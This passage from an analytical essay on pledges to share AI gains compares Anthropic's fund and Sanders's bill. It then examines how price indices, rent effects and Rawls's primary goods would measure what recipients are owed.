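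Even 15% is slightly too high, because each addition also increases the total number of shares. Five additions would bring the fund to about 14% if the company issued no other shares. Sales to outside investors reduce the percentage further. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in the listing (Anthropic, 2026), and at a valuation of $1.5 trillion the fund's original holding would be roughly 4.7% of the company.

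The filing also leaves every addition to the board's discretion, and the milestones are not adjusted for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, a share price that only kept up with them would pass the first milestone after about 14 years. The board could then enlarge the fund even though the shares' purchasing power had not risen since the listing.

### How proposals for public stakes compare

Sanders's bill, which has not become law, goes much further. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the federal government half of each company, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and could pay out 5% of their average market value each year, as dividends to taxpayers and spending on needs such as housing and health care.

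| | Anthropic's fund | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | 5%, with possible additions | 1% to 5% in press reports | 50% |
| Who would control it | Anthropic's board, until it approves another arrangement | Undecided | A seven-member federal commission |
| Yearly payout | No timetable announced | Undecided | Up to 5% of market value |
| When the company issues new shares | The percentage falls | Undecided | The fund receives half of them |

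The last row matters because AI companies issue many shares to investors and staff. Suppose a company has 100 shares, the public fund owns 50, and the company issues 10 more. Under the rule that Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes, the fund would receive 5 of the new shares and still own half the company. Without the rule, its stake would fall to about 45%.

The payout is harder to guarantee. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, gives the fund's size. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American, which matches Sanders's own estimate of the first yearly payment. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, Roll Call reports. If every shareholder received the same dividend per share, Anthropic would have to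 pay out about $75 billion a year at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which is more than its annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate.

A fund that can sell shares doesn't need to wait for dividends, but it has to find buyers and its stake shrinks with each sale. Anthropic's fund could do this, because the S-1 allows the company to sell, donate or transfer the fund's shares.

The freedom to sell also matters because AI shares may lose value just when rent takes up most of a family's income. The shares are likely to do best if households keep spending more on AI as it gets cheaper, but with σ at 0.5 they spend less. A fund could reduce that risk by exchanging some of its AI shares for land or for shares in a wide range of companies. Sanders's fund could not do this, so its payments would depend on AI companies' share prices even if most of the gains from AI went to landlords.

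## Purchasing power: price indices and whose costs they track

A pledge stated in purchasing power ties the amount owed to a price index rather than to the company's share price. If a company has promised $200 a month and the index rises by 10%, the company owes $220 a month, even if its share price has halved.

The best argument for purchasing power is that it lets recipients choose what to buy, and they usually know their own needs better than a company does. But the company must still pick a price index, and the choice matters a lot when relative prices change as much as they do in the example economy. There, a household that readily switches to cheaper goods would get 105 under one standard index and 19 under another.

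### Baskets and the cost of living

A fixed-basket index, like the one in the city example, can be built in two ways. Write p⁰ and q⁰ for the prices and quantities at the first date, and p¹ and q¹ for those at the second. The Laspeyres index uses the old basket, and the Paasche index uses the new one:

$$P_L = \frac{\sum_i p_i^1 q_i^0}{\sum_i p_i^0 q_i^0} \qquad\qquad P_P = \frac{\sum_i p_i^1 q_i^1}{\sum_i p_i^0 q_i^1}$$

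The IMF's *Introduction* to price index theory treats the two baskets as equally representative, which is a reason to average the results. The Fisher index is their geometric mean:

$$P_F = \sqrt{P_L \, P_P}$$

A pledge usually aims to protect a standard of living rather than a particular basket. In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs worked out what an index would need to measure in that case. The expenditure function, e(u, p), is the least money a household needs to reach a standard of living u at prices p. If f(q) is the standard of living that a set of purchases q provides, then

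$$e(u,p) = \min_q \Big\{ \sum_i p_i q_i \;:\; f(q) \ge u \Big\} \qquad\qquad P_K = \frac{e(u,p^1)}{e(u,p^0)}$$

The second formula is the Konüs cost-of-living index. It keeps the standard of living the same and lets the household change what it buys.

Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, explains how the baskets limit this index. A household can always return to its old standard of living by buying its old basket, so the cost of that standard can't rise by more than the Laspeyres index. By similar reasoning, the Paasche index is a lower limit if the pledge protects the new standard of living instead. In the example economy, the household divides its spending among goods in the same proportions at every income, so a single cost-of-living index applies to both standards and lies between the two limits.

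The obvious objection is that real households don't minimise costs like this. Diewert accepts that they may not even have consistent preferences, but points out that they do buy more of a product when its price falls substantially, a response that a fixed basket ignores.

### What each index pays in the example economy

Suppose a company promises to preserve the standard of living that cost a household 100 before AI. The old basket had 50 units each of automated and scarce goods. At the new prices, the automated goods cost 5 in total and the scarce goods cost 100, so the company pays 105 under the Laspeyres index.

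To find the cost-of-living payment, we need the household's expenditure function. With the CES preferences assumed earlier, the old standard now costs

$$100\left(\tfrac12 p_A^{\,1-\sigma} + \tfrac12 p_S^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

When σ is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of 0.1 and 2 to get 0.865, then squares that to get 0.749, so the payment is 74.9. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches the square root of 0.1 × 2, or 0.447, and the payment approaches 44.7. When σ is 2, the formula averages 1/0.1 and 1/2 to get 5.25, then divides 1 by that to get 0.190, so the payment is 19.0.

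The table also includes the Törnqvist index, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses for its chained consumer price index. It multiplies together the price ratios, each raised to the power of that good's average share of spending at the two dates:

$$P_T = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i^1}{p_i^0}\right)^{\frac12\left(s_i^0+s_i^1\right)}$$

| Payment to preserve a standard that cost 100 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
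|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (old basket) | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Paasche (new basket) | 44.7 | 19.0 | 10.5 |
| Fisher | 68.5 | 44.7 | 33.2 |
| Törnqvist | 71.9 | 44.7 | 22.7 |
| Cost-of-living index | 74.9 | 44.7 | 19.0 |

With the old basket, anyone who gets 105 can afford everything they bought before, so the company keeps its promise to recipients whatever σ turns out to be. But it may pay far more than it needs to. If σ is 2, a household with 105 could live more than five times as well as before, by its own standards.

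The lower payments are correct only if the household is as willing to switch between goods as the formula implies. With σ at 1, a payment of 44.7 buys 224 units of automated goods and 11 units of scarce goods, where the household used to have 50 of each. The company is therefore claiming that a household can lose almost four fifths of its living space and be no worse off, because it has so much more tutoring and legal advice. If σ is actually 0.5, the household needs 74.9 to maintain its old standard of living, and the payment supports only 60% of that standard.

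### Small price changes and chained indices

These indices usually agree closely. Suppose automated goods had become only 5% cheaper and scarce goods 5% more expensive. The Laspeyres payment would be 100, and the cost-of-living payment would be between 99.75 and 99.94 for the same three values of σ. Even with σ at 2, the Fisher payment would be within 0.001 of the cost-of-living payment.

For small price changes, the old basket overstates the cost of living by roughly σ/2 times the variance of the changes, so doubling the changes roughly quadruples the error. Diewert shows that the Fisher and Törnqvist indices remove most of this error when prices and quantities change little, and so give much the same answer. He warns that they may no longer measure the cost of living exactly when fluctuations are large. The fluctuations in the example economy are large, since one price falls by 90% and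 the other doubles.

A defender of purchasing power can reply that prices rarely change this much at once. A chained index compares each year with the one before and multiplies the results, so every step is small. Suppose the changes in the example economy take ten years, with automated goods getting about 21% cheaper each year and scarce goods about 7% more expensive. Using a Törnqvist index chained over those ten steps, the company would pay 74.8, 44.7 and 19.1 for the three values of σ, almost exactly the right amounts. It wouldn't have to estimate σ in advance, because households' changing purchases would reflect it.

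Chaining causes its own errors when prices go up and down. For example, customers at a shop might normally spend half their money on coffee. If the shop halves the price of coffee for a week, they stock up, and coffee takes 80% of spending. The next week the price returns to normal and coffee takes only 20%. A chained Törnqvist index ends about 10% below where it started, although every price is back to its old level. The fall gets more weight than the rise because customers who stocked up during the sale spend less on coffee afterwards. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (2025) identifies this "chain drift" as one of two main problems with indices based on shops' scanner data, and recommends formulas that compare many periods at once. A pledge could also avoid most of the drift by chaining yearly averages.

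As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on necessities, so a chained index gives necessities less weight over time, even though some recipients remain poor. In *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, Jaravel and Lashkari (2023) estimate that average real consumption per US household grew by 232% from 1955 to 2019, valued at 2019 prices and allowing for the way needs change with income. The usual method gives 270%. The difference is 0.18 percentage points a year, compared with 0.11 between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices over the same period. If AI makes most people much richer, an index chained to their spending could become a bad guide to the costs of people who remain poor.

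### New goods and better goods

An index also has to deal with goods that didn't exist when the pledge began. In 1926 terms, for example, what was the price of a smartphone? The economist John Hicks proposed using a reservation price, one just high enough that nobody would have bought the good. The arrival of the good then counts as a price fall from that level. With CES preferences and σ above 1, a new good that takes a share s of spending multiplies the cost of living by

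$$(1-s)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

If a household starts spending 10% of its money on a new AI service, the cost of its old standard of living falls by 10% when σ is 2 and by about 5% when σ is 3. A household that already had close substitutes gains less. The formula gives no usable answer when σ is 1 or below, because such a household would have bought the service at any price.

Statisticians rarely put a value on new goods in this way. They often just add them late, which is one reason why the Boskin Commission concluded that the US consumer price index (CPI) was too high. The US Senate Finance Committee appointed the commission in 1995, and it reported a year later that the CPI overstated the growth in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Gordon (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report*, a retrospective by one of its members, breaks the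 estimate down:

| Source of overstatement | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| People switch between categories, such as apples and bananas | 0.15 |
| People switch within a category, such as between kinds of apple | 0.25 |
| People switch to cheaper shops | 0.10 |
| New goods and better quality | 0.60 |

The commission examined 27 categories of spending to estimate the effect of changes in quality. Video recorders and mobile phones had entered the index a decade or more after they became common, when their prices had already fallen by 80% or more. If the CPI overstated inflation by the estimated 1.1 points a year for thirty years, a payment linked to it would end up almost 40% higher than recipients needed to keep their old standard of living.

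Some critics of the quality estimate thought the commission had paid too little attention to goods that got worse and had guessed too freely from research on similar products. Others thought it had undervalued new products. Gordon's later research found that the CPI had understated the growth of clothing prices and rents for much of the twentieth century. But newer data showed that people switched between categories more than the commission had thought, so Gordon raised the overall estimate for 1995–96 to between 1.2 and 1.3 points. After improvements to the index, Gordon put the error at about 0.8 points in 2006, or at least 1.0 with a fuller allowance for new products and longer lives. Brookings' *Measuring inflation* reports a 2017 estimate of 0.85 points by Brent Moulton, a former government statistician.

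More recent studies disagree about whether official indices overstate or understate inflation. Argente, Hsieh and Lee (2026), in *Inferring Prices from Quantities*, inferred price changes from what people bought between 1959 and 2019. They found that inflation was 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points a year higher than official prices implied, and suggest that statisticians may understate inflation by correcting for better quality alone. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics reported that official figures overstate import price inflation because they miss improvements in quality. So a drafter can't fix the index by subtracting a point a year, as some American politicians considered doing after the Boskin report. If Argente and colleagues are right, payments linked to official prices would be 9% to 26% too low after thirty years.

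AI has made these problems worse. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) examines a category whose price had fallen by about 5% a year since the late 1990s, but rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. Part of the increase came from flash drives, whose price rose about 70% as data centres bought up memory chips. Software companies also added AI features to their subscriptions, and may have raised prices to cover the cost of running them. A customer who pays more for a spreadsheet with an AI assistant is getting a better product, but the index includes no explicit adjustment for software quality. Barbarino and colleagues calculate that adjusting for quality, and excluding items that don't belong in the category, could eliminate well over half the increase.

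The effect on a pledge would have depended on which official price index it named. Software makes up 1.2% of the Federal Reserve's preferred index, excluding food and energy, and added about two thirds of a percentage point to that index's annual inflation rate. Software's weight in the CPI is only 0.035% on the same basis, so the same price increase added about 0.03 points.

Even specialists find it hard to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, adjust their estimate of US AI output for quality using the prices AI companies charge software developers. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which covers 3,208 AI models from 86 providers, finds that the measured fall in price depends almost entirely on the method. Reasoning models, which generate more text before they answer, have kept buyers' costs from falling even as the price per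 unit of text has dropped. A pledge that relies on a price index should therefore state which index it uses, who calculates it and what happens if the method changes.

### Whose costs an average index measures

An index that is accurate for the average household can still be badly wrong for the people a pledge is supposed to help. Suppose a poorer household spent 80% of its money on scarce goods at the old prices and has a σ of 1. Its old standard of living now costs 0.1^0.2 × 2^0.8 ≈ 1.099 times as much as before, so it needs 109.9 to maintain it. Under an index based on the average household, it receives 44.7, which supports about 41% of its old standard of living.

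A payment based on a fixed average basket would have been 105, or 96% of what the poorer household needs. That basket overstates the average household's costs by enough to cover most of the extra rent. If a company switched to the cost-of-living index on economists' advice, the average payment would become more accurate, but the poorest recipients would lose more than half their money.

Most official indices tilt further towards richer people because they add up everyone's spending before working out the weights. Suppose one household spends 300, with 40% on scarce goods, and our poorer household spends 100, with 80% on scarce goods. Together they spend 200 out of 400 on scarce goods, so the weight is 50%, and a payment tied to the index would be 44.7 for each 100 of old spending. An index that counted each household equally would use the average of 40% and 80%, which is 60%, and the payment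 would be 60.3. That is still only 55% of what the poorer household needs.

Economists call an index plutocratic if it weights households by their spending, and democratic if it weights them equally. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains that spending weights maintain the purchasing power of each pound spent. A promise to people has more reason to count people equally. Equal household weights don't quite do that, because a family of five counts the same as someone living alone, but a drafter could multiply each household's weight by its number of members.

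The measured gap between the two kinds of index has been modest. ONS's *Democratic indices* (2014) found that the UK's CPI rose about 0.3 points a year less than an index that weights households equally between 2003 and 2014. For the United States, Martin's *Democratic Aggregation* (2022) found gaps of 0.08 points with the standard formula and 0.19 with the Törnqvist formula from late 2002 to mid-2021.

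Part of Martin's larger figure comes from the timing of big purchases. Suppose ten households each pay $1,000 in rent this month and one of them also buys a $9,000 car. Cars account for 47% of total spending, but the average household's share is only 9%, because nine households bought none. A monthly democratic index would therefore give cars too little weight and rent too much, even if all ten households buy cars equally often. When Martin grouped similar households to reduce this effect, the gap fell to about 0.05 points.

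Small yearly gaps in inflation between income groups can add up. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lower income, higher inflation* reports that prices have risen by 64% since 2005 for the lowest-income American households and by 57% for the highest. In the BLS's *Annualized R-CPI-I inflation rate, by index population, 2006–23*, the rates are 2.66% a year for the bottom fifth and 2.38% for the top fifth. Housing costs also rose faster for the bottom fifth, while food prices rose at almost the same rate for everyone. Over the longer period that Jaravel and Lashkari studied, prices rose by 875% at the bottom of the income distribution and by 700% at the top.

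Jaravel (2024), in *Distributional Consumer Price Indices*, calculated that the gap in real income between the top and bottom fifths of American households grew by 15.6% between 2002 and 2019 when measured with a single price index, and by 22.6% with a separate index for each group. By the end of 2023, another 2.3 million people would have counted as poor if the official poverty line had followed poor people's costs. Rent, cars, air fares, cigarettes and electricity explain over 60% of the difference in inflation between the top and bottom fifths.

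The pattern has exceptions. From May 2020 to May 2022, for example, prices rose most for middle-income Americans, who spend a larger share of their money on cars and petrol. The historical gap is also far smaller than in the example economy, where the old standard of living becomes 10% more expensive for the poorer household and 67% cheaper for the richer one. The historical data are good evidence that rent can make an average index unfair to poor people, but a poor guide to how unfair the index would be after a twentyfold change in relative prices.

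A defender of purchasing power can answer that each group should have its own price index. The IMF's *An Introduction to CPI Methodology* notes that an index for adjusting pensions could reflect only what pensioners buy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) already publishes indices by income, and a company could use the one for the poorest fifth. But the BLS warns that these research indices may have larger errors than the official ones, and it plans to release them only once a year.

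These indices also apply the same price changes to everyone within a category, which hides some of the inflation that poor people face. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (Chen, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) found that the cheapest versions of goods rose most in price in 2021–23. Many households switched to cheaper products, which exposed them more to the fastest price increases.

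The choice of formula also matters for a group index. A fixed basket for the poorer household in the example economy would cost 162, far more than the 109.9 it needs. Income may be the wrong way to group people. A doubling of rents would raise a tenant's costs but not those of a retired couple next door who have the same income and own their flat. Separate indices for tenants and homeowners would make more sense for a pledge about AI.

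### Fixed sums and the central bank

A company could avoid all these disputes by promising a fixed sum in dollars, but the sum's value would depend partly on the central bank. AI can change how much rent costs relative to tutoring, but monetary policy largely determines whether prices overall rise or fall.

Central banks such as the Federal Reserve aim for inflation of about 2% a year. elsiejang1's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes an alternative, proposed by the economists George Selgin and David Beckworth, in which the central bank keeps total spending on a steady path and lets prices fall when productivity rises. In Beckworth's example, AI makes output grow by 6% a year while total spending grows by 4%, so prices fall by about 2%. Anyone with a steady income would share in the gains without a tax or a fund.

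After twenty years of 2% inflation, the company's payment of $200 a month would buy what $135 buys today. If prices instead fell by 2% a year over the same period, the same $200 would buy what $300 buys today.

In the example economy, household income stays at 100 while the average cost of living falls to 44.7 (with σ at 1), much as Selgin and Beckworth would want. A fixed payment of 100 then supports 2.24 times the old average standard of living. If the central bank instead created enough money to keep the average cost of living unchanged, all prices and incomes would be 2.24 times as high. Scarce goods would cost 4.47, and the fixed payment would support the old average standard. The same payment would support 91% of the poorer household's old standard if the average cost of living fell, and 41% if the central bank kept it unchanged.

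elsiejang1 sees several problems with relying on falling prices. An AI company with a monopoly might keep its prices high, and people who lose all their income can't buy anything however cheap it gets. elsiejang1 is less worried about uneven price changes, because slightly more expensive food and housing would matter little if the cost of most other things collapsed. That is correct for small increases. With σ at 1, the poorer household gains from cheap automated goods as long as the price of scarce goods rises by less than 78%. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 37%. The household loses in the example economy because the price doubles.

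Linking the payment to an index protects recipients from these decisions by the central bank, but it also means that a successful AI industry can owe people less. Under the average cost-of-living index, a payment of 100 falls to 44.7, so the household keeps its old standard of living while all the extra gains go to others. A company that wants to share growth would have to promise that the payment's purchasing power will rise, or at least that its dollar amount will never fall.

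### Equal payments in different countries

A worldwide pledge has to say whether people in different countries should get equal dollars or equal purchasing power. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova proposes a global dividend paid directly to individuals, starting with the poorest communities, and argues that even modest payments might buy a lot if AI makes goods much cheaper.

Giving people equal purchasing power sends most of the money to rich countries, even though it sounds fairer than giving them equal amounts of money. In the earlier example, a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and $3 in Jaipur. If a fund has $33 to divide between one person in each city, it must send $30 to Chicago and $3 to Jaipur for each person to get one haircut. If it sends each of them $16.50 instead, the person in Jaipur can buy five and a half haircuts and the person in Chicago about half of one.

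An AI company might charge the same dollar price for a subscription in Jaipur and Chicago. The person in Jaipur could then buy only a tenth as much AI with $3 as the person in Chicago could with $30, even though the two payments would be equal under an index based on haircuts. Purchasing power parity hides this difference because it averages over many goods.

Equal dollars are therefore the better starting point if the aim is to help the poorest. The fund could set the first payment in dollars and then adjust it for each country's inflation and changes in the exchange rate. For example, if Indian prices doubled while the rupee held steady against the dollar, the payment in Jaipur would double too. The fund would need enough money to cover these increases, and it would have to trust each country's statistics.

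### Payments that raise rents

A payment that a company calculates at today's rents can fall short because the payment can push rents up. Song's model, discussed earlier, shows when this happens, and the example economy shows how much of the money could go to landlords. Suppose the company uses money from outside the city to pay every household an extra 20. The price of automated goods stays at 0.1, the amount of land is fixed, and landlords live elsewhere.

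When σ is 1, each household spends half its new income of 120 on scarce goods. The supply stays at 25 units per household, so the price rises from 2 to 2.40. Each household spends 10 more on the same flats and 10 more on automated goods, so landlords end up with half the payment. Living standards rise by 9.5%, compared with the 20% the company might have expected.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
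| Price of scarce goods after the payment | 2.44 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Landlords' share of the payment | 90% | 50% | 2% |

Landlords gain most when households are least willing to substitute automated goods for living space. They would gain less if builders could add flats or if the money came from people who would otherwise have bid for the same land. A smaller programme would also raise rents less. If only one household in ten received the extra 20, rents would rise by 2% with σ at 1. Recipients would be about 19% better off, and everyone else about 1% worse off.

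Index-linking makes the payment more expensive without stopping the rise in rents. To raise everyone's standard of living by 20% with σ at 1, the company would have to pay each household 44, of which landlords would get 22. In a city where all households spent 80% of their money on scarce goods, the company would have to pay each household 149.

A tax on land can recover the landlords' gain. Landlords can't reduce the supply of land, and they already charge as much as tenants will pay, so the tax shouldn't raise rents further. Suppose the city taxes away the whole increase in rent and shares the proceeds equally among households. That money also pushes up rents, the city taxes the new increase, and so on. The original 20 for each household eventually grows to 40. Of this, 20 passes from tenants to landlords to the city and back to tenants, while the other 20 buys automated goods and raises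 living standards by 18%.

The tax wouldn't create more land, so each household would still have 25 units. The city would also need to value land separately from the buildings on it, since a tax on buildings could discourage new construction. A government could combine such a tax with its own sharing pledge. A company can't levy taxes, so it would have to rely on the city to do so or accept that some of its money will go to landlords.

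## Primary goods: Rawls's list and the problem of weighting it

A person can receive a payment that keeps all its purchasing power and still lose a job, a say at work and any realistic chance of a better position. A price index can't measure those losses, because none of these things has a price. Rawls's list of primary goods is broader, with money as only one item. But anyone who uses the list has to decide how much of one good makes up for less of another, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to do that.

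### What is on the list

Rawls grouped the primary goods under five headings in an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and explained why people need each of them.

| Primary good | What people need it for |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and political liberties | Forming and revising their own view of a good life, and exercising a sense of justice |
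| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation, with varied opportunities to choose from | Pursuing their aims, and changing them |
| Powers of offices and positions of responsibility | Using their abilities to govern themselves and work with others |
| Income and wealth | Achieving a wide range of aims, whatever they happen to be |
| The social bases of self-respect | Having a sense of their own worth and the confidence to pursue their aims |

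All five are features of institutions or of people's position within them, so outsiders can check them without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. Under the last heading, Rawls counts institutional facts such as equal legal rights, not the feeling of self-respect itself. He also considers what people can expect over a complete life, so a temporary payment counts for little. A pledge of $200 a month comes to $4,800 over two years and $120,000 over fifty.

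### Why Rawls didn't use welfare

Rawls chose primary goods mainly because people disagree deeply about what makes a life go well. A monk and a racing driver may never agree on how to compare their happiness, but both need legal rights and some money. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published 1971), he argues that primary goods are the most feasible basis for a common measure "that reasonable persons can accept".

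Rawls accepts that equal shares won't produce equal satisfaction. Someone with expensive tastes gets less satisfaction from the same income, but he thinks adults can take responsibility for their tastes. Society provides fair shares of primary goods, and citizens adjust their aims to the shares they can expect.

This argument assumes that people have had time to adjust. In the essay for Sen and Williams, Rawls describes people who have adjusted their likes and dislikes over their lives to the income they could reasonably expect. A translator who trained for ten years before AI could do the work had no chance to do this. Rawls's argument is therefore weaker for people whose prospects AI changes suddenly than for their children, who can plan around the new prices.

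### How the difference principle uses the list

Rawls judges a society's major institutions by two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance to reach the better positions and the inequalities do as much as possible for the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last condition the difference principle. It applies only once equal liberties and fair opportunity are in place, so a society can't offer people more money in exchange for either.

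Suppose a government can make AI companies share 5%, 20% or 50% of their gains. Heavier sharing discourages investment, so total gains come to 1,000, 900 or 300, and the least advantaged receive 50, 180 or 150. Under the difference principle, the government should choose 20%, because the least advantaged receive the most, although the total would be larger at 5%. The companies' owners could keep the other 720, though Rawls would stop fortunes from growing so large that they had "unjust effects on the political system".

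A drafter also has to identify the least advantaged. Rawls suggests counting either everyone with no more than about an unskilled worker's income and wealth, or everyone with less than half the median. AI gives a reason to prefer the second test. If it makes only mental work cheap, labourers could come to earn more than many office workers, and an unskilled worker's income would no longer be at the bottom of the distribution.

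Rawls often simplifies further and lets income and wealth stand for the whole list. Once a society has secured equal liberties and fair opportunity, only income and wealth, powers, and the bases of self-respect can differ between people. He also assumes that people with more authority are generally better off in other respects, so ranking people by income should give roughly the same order as ranking them by the whole list.

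In the essay for Sen and Williams, he calls this the "simplest form" of the difference principle and acknowledges that it avoids the index problem. He adds that this form presumably can't settle the dispute between private ownership and democratic socialism, which depends partly on how much weight powers and self-respect get. For the same reason, it couldn't settle whether AI companies should give the public cash or voting shares.

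AI could also break the connection between money and authority. A former office manager with a generous dividend might have more money than before but no longer direct anyone's work.

Even the simplest form of the primary goods metric has an advantage over average purchasing power. Rawls would weight goods from the standpoint of the least advantaged, so a pledge that followed him would track the poorer household's costs in the example economy. The average cost-of-living index badly understates those costs.

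### Whether the list suits a company's pledge

Rawls intended primary goods only for questions of justice about what he calls the basic structure, the way a society's major institutions assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Other relationships need other standards, as when we choose a birthday present by what the person would like, or a doctor considers what a patient medically needs. A company's pledge is voluntary, so it might seem more like a birthday present than part of the basic structure.

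One reply appeals to the law that makes a pledge binding. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, argues that the difference principle applies to much of property and contract law. A windfall clause is a contract, but even if the principle governs the rules of contract, it need not govern what each contract promises. For example, fair rules still leave two people free to agree on any price for a used car.

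The size of the pledge is a better reason to use Rawls's list. Rawls makes the basic structure his primary subject because its effects are "so profound and pervasive, and present from birth". A fund that supplied a third of most households' income would shape people's prospects just as deeply, whoever set it up, but a payment of $49 a person, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' example for 2060, would not. A government that shares AI gains through taxes or public ownership changes the basic structure directly.

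A company might also choose Rawls's list because it doesn't know its recipients personally and needs a standard that strangers can check. A worldwide pledge would need a further argument, because Rawls designed the difference principle for members of a single society.

### The index problem

Write g₁, …, gₙ for the amounts of n primary goods that one person has, and h₁, …, hₙ for the amounts that another has. An index I turns each bundle into a single number, which shows who has more overall. It should at least satisfy a condition called dominance:

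$$\text{if } g_k > h_k \text{ for every good } k, \text{ then } I(g) > I(h)$$

The trouble starts when one person has more of some goods and less of others. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff asks in *The Indexing Problem* (Wolff, 2022) how anyone should choose between two arrangements if one offers more opportunity but less wealth. The simplest index is a weighted sum:

$$I(g) = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_n g_n$$

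Any positive weights satisfy dominance, but different weights can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose one plan would give the poorest people 60 units of income and 40 of opportunity, and another would give them 40 and 70. With equal weights, the second plan scores higher, 110 to 100. If income counts double, the first plan scores higher, 160 to 150.

Rawls tries to reduce the problem by weighting the goods only for the least advantaged, because people above them often have more of every good that varies between people. He sets the weights by asking which combination of goods a representative member of the group would rationally prefer, and he accepts that this involves "intuitive estimates". But someone drafting the commitment may need the weights to identify the least advantaged in the first place. For example, it isn't obvious whether a displaced manager with a dividend is worse off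 than a cleaner with a secure job and a seat on the works council.

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that weighting several primary goods was in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare, a comparison Rawls had hoped to avoid. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, cites this remark along with Rawls's view that choosing the weights is "a moral and practical problem", not one of scientific measurement. If Rawls is right, a company can't leave the choice of weights to its statisticians.

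### When goods take the place of voters

The economist Charles Plott published an impossibility result for Rawls's theory in *Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1978). Douglas Blair later used social choice theory to work out which indices of primary goods are compatible with Rawls's analysis. He found only very simple, unattractive ones, in which some goods count for vastly more than others.

Arrow's theorem about voting shows how such a result can arise. Let each primary good "vote" by ranking people's positions according to how much of that good they have. Now assume four things:

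- Any combination of rankings can occur.
- A position with more of every good ranks higher overall.
- The overall ranking of two positions depends only on which has more of each good, not on how much more.
- The overall ranking is complete and never goes round in a circle.

With three or more positions, Arrow's theorem implies that a single good must settle every comparison in which people have different amounts of it. A majority vote among the goods fails, for example, because it can produce a circle:

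| Position | Income | Opportunity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend recipient | High | Low | Medium |
| Apprentice | Medium | High | Low |
| Local councillor | Low | Medium | High |

The dividend recipient has more income and authority than the apprentice. The apprentice has more income and opportunity than the councillor, and the councillor has more opportunity and authority than the dividend recipient.

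The problem comes from assuming that amounts don't matter. A drafter can drop that assumption for goods with units, such as floor space or dollars, and use a weighted sum. Dropping it is much harder for authority or self-respect, because nobody knows what twice as much self-respect would be. Rawls gives liberty absolute priority over money. But if income had the same priority over authority, an extra dollar would outweigh any loss of control over one's work.

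### When people want different things

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, even if the index contains only income, the simplest form of the difference principle is incompatible with the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. Rawls reports this result in the essay for Sen and Williams. Suppose everyone earns 100 for a 40-hour week but would rather earn 80 for 30 hours. The shorter week would lower the income of the worst off, so an index of income alone counts it as a loss.

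Rawls didn't think this conflict with the Pareto principle was serious, because his theory gives the principle only a subordinate role. That reply is good if people's preferences threaten someone's liberty, but less convincing when everyone just wants Fridays off.

Adding more goods to the index doesn't remove the conflict. Fleurbaey proves that dominance, applied to all bundles, contradicts people's own preferences unless everyone ranks the bundles the same way. The example economy's two goods are enough to show why. Suppose a carpenter who needs workshop space values one scarce unit as much as ten automated ones, while a student values one unit of either good equally.

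| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| The carpenter with 25 scarce and 110 automated units is better off than the student with 20 and 100 | More of both goods |
| The student with 20 and 100 is better off than the student with 50 and 20 | The student's preferences |
| The student with 50 and 20 is better off than the carpenter with 45 and 15 | More of both goods |
| The carpenter with 45 and 15 is better off than the carpenter with 25 and 110 | The carpenter's preferences |

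Together, the four comparisons imply that the carpenter with 25 and 110 is better off than the same carpenter with the same 25 and 110. Each step seems reasonable, so we have to give up either dominance or respect for what people want.

### Arneson's dilemma

In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson argued that this difficulty presents Rawls with a dilemma. If everyone's index uses the same weights, it overrides the preferences of people who value the goods differently. A company that weighted scarce and automated goods equally would assume that the carpenter wants what the student wants. If the weights follow each person's preferences, the index seems to become a measure of welfare, and Rawls would lose his alternative to welfare.

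The economist John Roemer objected that an index could agree with each person's ranking of bundles without measuring how satisfied anyone is. Fleurbaey works out how. He shows that three requirements can't all hold if an index is to tell people's situations apart, and that giving up each one leads to a different kind of index:

| Requirement given up | Resulting index |
|---|---|
| Respecting each person's own preferences | The same weights for everyone |
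| Using only how people rank bundles, not how satisfied they are | A welfare measure |
| Ignoring how people rank bundles that they don't have | A comparison with a reference bundle |

To use a reference bundle, we ask how many copies of it a person would find exactly as good as what they have. Let the reference bundle be one unit of each good. The carpenter's 25 scarce and 110 automated units are worth 360 automated units to the carpenter, and the reference bundle is worth 11, so the carpenter has the equivalent of about 33 copies. The student's 20 scarce and 100 automated units are equivalent to 60 copies. The student ranks higher despite having less of both goods, because the carpenter values the scarce good much more than the automated one and has little of it.

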